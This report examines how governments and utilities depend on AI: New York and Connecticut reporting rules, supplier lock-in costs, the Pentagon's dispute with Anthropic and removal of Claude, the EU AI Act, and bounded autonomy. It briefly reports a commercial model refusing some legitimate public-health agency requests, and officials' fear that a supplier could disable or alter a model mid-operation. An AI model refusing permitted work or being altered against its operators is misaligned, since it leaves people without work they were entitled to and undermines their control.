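A utility can prepare for a misbehaving agent only if its managers know where they use AI, who can change it, and what they would do without it. Regulators have only recently started to ask utilities where they use AI. Contracts help determine who can change a system, and laws could require a utility to prove it can operate without one.

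### What regulators ask utilities

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by about 16 November, and the utilities must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The audit covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

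The commission wants to know how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. Identifying the type would improve on the federal reports that Crichton and colleagues reviewed, which often left it unclear. The commission plans to use the answers to decide what further rules it needs.

A list of systems doesn't measure dependence, though. An entry such as "machine learning, outage modelling" could describe a program that staff consult once a month or one that decides where every repair crew goes. Regulators could learn much more by asking four further questions, shown here with invented answers for the town's water pumps.

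| Question | Possible answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the service stay above its minimum with the AI off? | Six hours without staff, indefinitely with a keeper on site | Operational dependence |
| When did staff last run it that way? | In March, for 12 hours | Whether the first answer is more than a guess |
| How many of ten planted errors did staff catch? | Seven | Skill dependence |
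| Who can change the alarm threshold? | Only the supplier | Supplier dependence |

In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that the review would cover electric, gas and water systems, and that Tong and Coleman cited statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, they asked for details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved.

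Answers to the question about vendors could show whether several utilities rely on the same company's software, which no single utility can see. But the regulator doesn't have to grant the petition and may decide on a narrower review.

### A kill switch does not do the work

More than half of US federal agencies are planning trials of AI agents, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting an agent down, according to the business news site PYMNTS. An agency that is only planning a trial has little to shut down yet, so the share of agencies already using agents that have such a procedure would be more informative.

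Besides a shutdown procedure, an agency also needs enough staff to do the agent's work. PYMNTS reports that Virginia used agents to scan regulatory documents and cut permit processing time by nearly 80%. Suppose a permit office receives 100 applications a week, and a clerk can process 20 by hand or 100 with an agent's help. The office used to employ five clerks and now keeps two. Even if it shuts the agent down without any problems, the two clerks can process only 40 applications a week, so the backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 600 after ten weeks.

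The office could clear this backlog in six weeks once the agent is working again, because the two clerks can process 200 applications a week. A World Economic Forum framework described by PYMNTS maps 70 government functions and rates half of them as ready for agents now. The leading ones are managing appointments, checking documents and giving the public information. A short interruption to any of these would usually do much less harm than an interruption to the water supply.

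Agents that work across several departments would be harder to replace. In Al Hammadi's *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, Deloitte consultants argue that the emirate could become the world's first "AI-native government", with agents that gather information from different government systems and complete administrative processes. If such an agent failed, staff in each department would need to know whom to contact in the others, which records to request and in what order.

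Deloitte's consultants recommend giving agents only as much independence as a task needs, keeping people in charge of riskier decisions, and recording every action. The advice is sensible, although Deloitte was also presenting its own AI products in Abu Dhabi. A department could follow all of this advice and still be unable to issue a licence if the agent were switched off.

### Why leaving a supplier is expensive

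An agency that buys a data platform usually becomes more dependent on the supplier each year, even if the contract stays the same. The supplier stores records and the links between them in its own format, which a rival's software may not be able to read. Staff learn the platform's screens and build their routines around them. Other systems start to send data to the platform or rely on its results, and the agency would have to rebuild each of these connections if it switched suppliers.

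In an invented example, an agency works out what it would cost to leave.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the records | One project | £1 million |
| Rebuilding connections | 40 × £50,000 | £2 million |
| Retraining staff | 1,000 people × 5 days × £200 | £1 million |
| Running both systems for a year | One year's overlap | £3 million |
| Total | | £7 million |

If the next contract lasts five years, then

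extra the supplier can charge each year = cost of leaving / length of contract = £7 million / 5 = £1.4 million.

The supplier could charge up to £1.4 million a year more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving. If departments add another 40 connections, the figure rises to £1.8 million, though each connection may have been a sensible decision. The agency can reduce its dependence with a contract that requires the supplier to export the records in an open format and document every connection. If this halves the first two costs, the figure falls to £1.1 million.

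Palantir, whose ELITE software helps US immigration officers choose where to go, also operates the Maven Smart System. Maven is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Connections to many sources make such a platform useful but also expensive to replace.

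Maven also contained Claude, a large language model made by the American AI company Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic while keeping Palantir.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute, which is mostly uncontested. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

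In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He presented the restrictions as limits of the product rather than criticism of the department's operations. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

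The department argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must decide how the military uses lawful tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. A commander could hardly wait for such a call during an attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

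On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, later noted that these threats were contradictory because they implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

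Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but allowed six months for departments that needed time to replace them. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic, and formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

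### How long it took to remove Claude

Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to do this before the order, and a good inventory would already have listed the dependencies and alternatives.

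The agencies removed Claude quickly, but their speed doesn't show how much they had relied on it. A department following the president's order could block a chatbot in an hour whether it lost almost nothing or a great deal. Measuring the loss would require comparing the same staff's work before and after the removal.

The Pentagon took much longer, missing its deadline by more than three weeks. On 11 September, ten days after the deadline, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that classified work was still moving to other systems. The department did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until after a court ruling on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

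People familiar with the department's work told the BBC that until shortly before the announcement, staff were still using Claude for research, intelligence analysis and military operations against Iran. They described it as a fundamental tool for processing large amounts of information. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such tools are hard to remove once they are part of a larger system.

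Kahn's explanation is plausible, but the BBC found no clear reason for the delay. Officials may also have been reluctant to change an intelligence tool during a conflict, and they may have hoped for a settlement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract terms.

The Pentagon showed that a state can drop an important AI supplier against that supplier's wishes. But it had unusual advantages: money, a choice among Google, xAI and OpenAI, and an offer from Anthropic to help with the move. A city that wants to replace the only company able to maintain its traffic software may have none of these. Replacing Maven would probably be harder than removing Claude, because many more systems would have to change at once.

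The removal also didn't test a manual fallback. Analysts who switch from Claude to OpenAI's model still use AI to read their documents, so the Pentagon may depend less on one company but just as much on AI. To test its dependence on AI, the Pentagon would have to give some analysts a week's real documents and no language model, then compare what they found and how long they took with the results of analysts who had one.

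The government also kept looking for ways to work with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on the company's new model, Mythos. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it, although NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's products only weeks before. A government that can leave a supplier may still want to return when that supplier has a better product.

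### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth used two different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
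| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The department won, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary planning sabotage. She accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, but found it illegal for the government to try to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from defence contractors' unrelated business.

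The appeals court in Washington held that motive did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority considered this a way of manipulating the product. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop Claude from performing national-security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon ban Anthropic from its own systems and contracts, but not from the whole government.

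Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority's reading is broad enough that a government could use it against any company that sells a language model, since they all train their models to behave in some ways and not others.

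The case is not over, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

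### Can a supplier bind a government?

The dispute separates four ways in which a supplier can limit what a government does with its software.

| Method | What happened with Claude | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The terms prohibited two uses, but Anthropic could neither see nor block them | Renegotiate or change supplier |
| Training | A model may refuse some requests | Test it on realistic cases and keep a second model available |
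| New versions | A new model may behave differently from the old one | Keep the old version until the new one passes the tests |
| Remote control | The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery | Use a copy that the supplier cannot reach |

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to do either. A delivered model does not change, and the department or its contractors must test and install any updated version. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court still saw a risk because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory provide updates.

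An AI model's training can limit how a government uses it, even when nobody intends this. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Such refusals delay work in a laboratory, but an intelligence officer might not have time to wait. Because a model can accept 1,000 test requests and refuse the next one, testing reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

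In Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. The objection is reasonable for a system that soldiers depend on in combat. It is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department could do, but a much weaker reason to punish the first supplier elsewhere.

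A supplier's refusal can also protect citizens. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI will replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an abusive order. A company that won't allow its model to be used for mass surveillance could restore some of that protection. The protection was weak in this case because the Pentagon could turn to other companies. In January 2026, Hegseth had also ordered the department to require "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

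Such protection also weakens democratic control, because voters don't choose the heads of AI companies. A company that can refuse to support surveillance could also refuse to support a military operation that most voters want. Legislators could settle the matter more fairly by limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. Those limits would apply whichever model the government used, and voters could change them.

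### The European Union's AI Act

According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service.

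A learned controller that could overload power lines would probably qualify. A model that only calculates the cheapest hour to run a pump might not, if a separate rule stops the tank from running dry. Borderline cases matter because FirstEnergy's alarm program controlled no equipment either.

The Act also covers only AI, not automation in general. The Maeslant barrier's software follows written rules, so it would probably fall outside the Act, although a failure could flood Rotterdam. A government that wants to limit dependence should look at what happens when a system stops, whether or not the system learned from data.

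Once the high-risk duties apply, companies will have to document their systems, show that they are robust, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. The Act allows fully automatic operation, but people must be able to oversee the system and deal with its effects. Where relevant, the system must have limits it can't override, and its overseers must have the necessary skills, training and authority.

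The duty to provide oversight is useful, but experiments on human supervisors give reason to doubt that they will catch most errors. The duty also does not require a manual fallback. A water company could comply by giving a well-trained engineer a screen, a stop button and full authority to use it. If the engineer pressed the button and nobody could run the pumps by hand, the town would still lose its water.

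International standards bodies have published more detailed advice, most of it voluntary. One document discusses adding safety functions that don't use AI to AI-controlled equipment, such as a float switch that cuts the power to a pump when the tank is full. Another stresses that people should be able to see what a system is doing, take control in time, and check beforehand that they can do so.

Taking manual control for a few minutes is much easier than running a service manually for a week. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so three posts take 504 hours, or 13 people working 40 hours each. A utility with four trained operators could pass a test of taking control, but at 40 hours each they could staff those three posts for only about two days.

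### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI in critical infrastructure should have bounded autonomy, acting independently only within limits that people set. They focus mainly on embodied AI, such as drones that inspect power lines, but apply the idea more widely. They expect AI to cope with ordinary variation but struggle with crises unlike anything in its training data. People can interpret new situations better, although stress and too much information impair their judgement.

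They propose four ways to divide the work. The examples in the last column come from systems described in earlier sections.

| Form of oversight | What people do | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Set safety limits and backups beforehand | Routine work and decisions too fast for people | A relay that cuts off a damaged power line |
| On the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Stable operation and predicting maintenance | The operating team at the Maeslant barrier |
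| In the loop | Approve each important action | Restoring a service and other decisions with serious consequences | An operator who approves each step in restarting a grid |
| In command | Set goals, limits and the conditions for involving senior officials | Disasters and unexpected crises | The Dutch government, which put the barrier's closing conditions into law |

One system can use several of these at once, as the Maeslant barrier does, or switch between them. Closing the barrier has serious consequences and the team usually has hours to decide, which suggests that a person should approve the closure. But the designers chose automation to avoid human error. Sharma and Pursiainen list many factors to consider, including risk, speed and the strengths of people and machines, but a list can't settle which should count most. Engineers would need to measure how often people and software each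 make the wrong decision, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* doesn't test this.

Switching between forms of oversight is also difficult because the proposal gives people more control during a crisis, when they may be out of practice and their screens may be wrong. Someone must also notice that the crisis has begun, which the Ohio operators did not do in time in 2003. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend substantial investment in simulations and exercises, which would give staff practice, but a utility would also need a separate alarm to signal when staff should take over.

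### Do the rules require a working fallback?

The table compares these rules and recommendations with advice from earlier sections.

| Rule or recommendation | Binding? | What it says about managing without the system |
|---|---|---|
| New York's reporting order | Yes | Makes utilities report their use of AI |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | Makes companies provide for human oversight |
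| International standards documents | Mostly voluntary | Stress that people must be able to take control |
| NIST's guide to operational technology | No | Recommends designing for a step-by-step return to manual operation |
| CISA's guidance with other countries' agencies | No | Warns that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand |
| Expert panel on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal | No | Recommends realistic tests of restarting the grid at least every three years |

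The expert panel comes closest to asking for a tested fallback, but its advice is nonbinding and concerns restarting a grid after a blackout. The two binding measures concern identifying where AI is used and overseeing it, so a utility could comply with both without ever switching its software off as a test.

A regulator could require such a test. For example, a water company might have to run one district without its learned software for 48 hours each year, then report how long the service stayed above the minimum and how many staff it needed. The company could start in mild weather and move on to harder conditions, since a badly planned test could interrupt the supply. For jobs too fast for people, the regulator should instead ask for a test of a simpler automatic backup.
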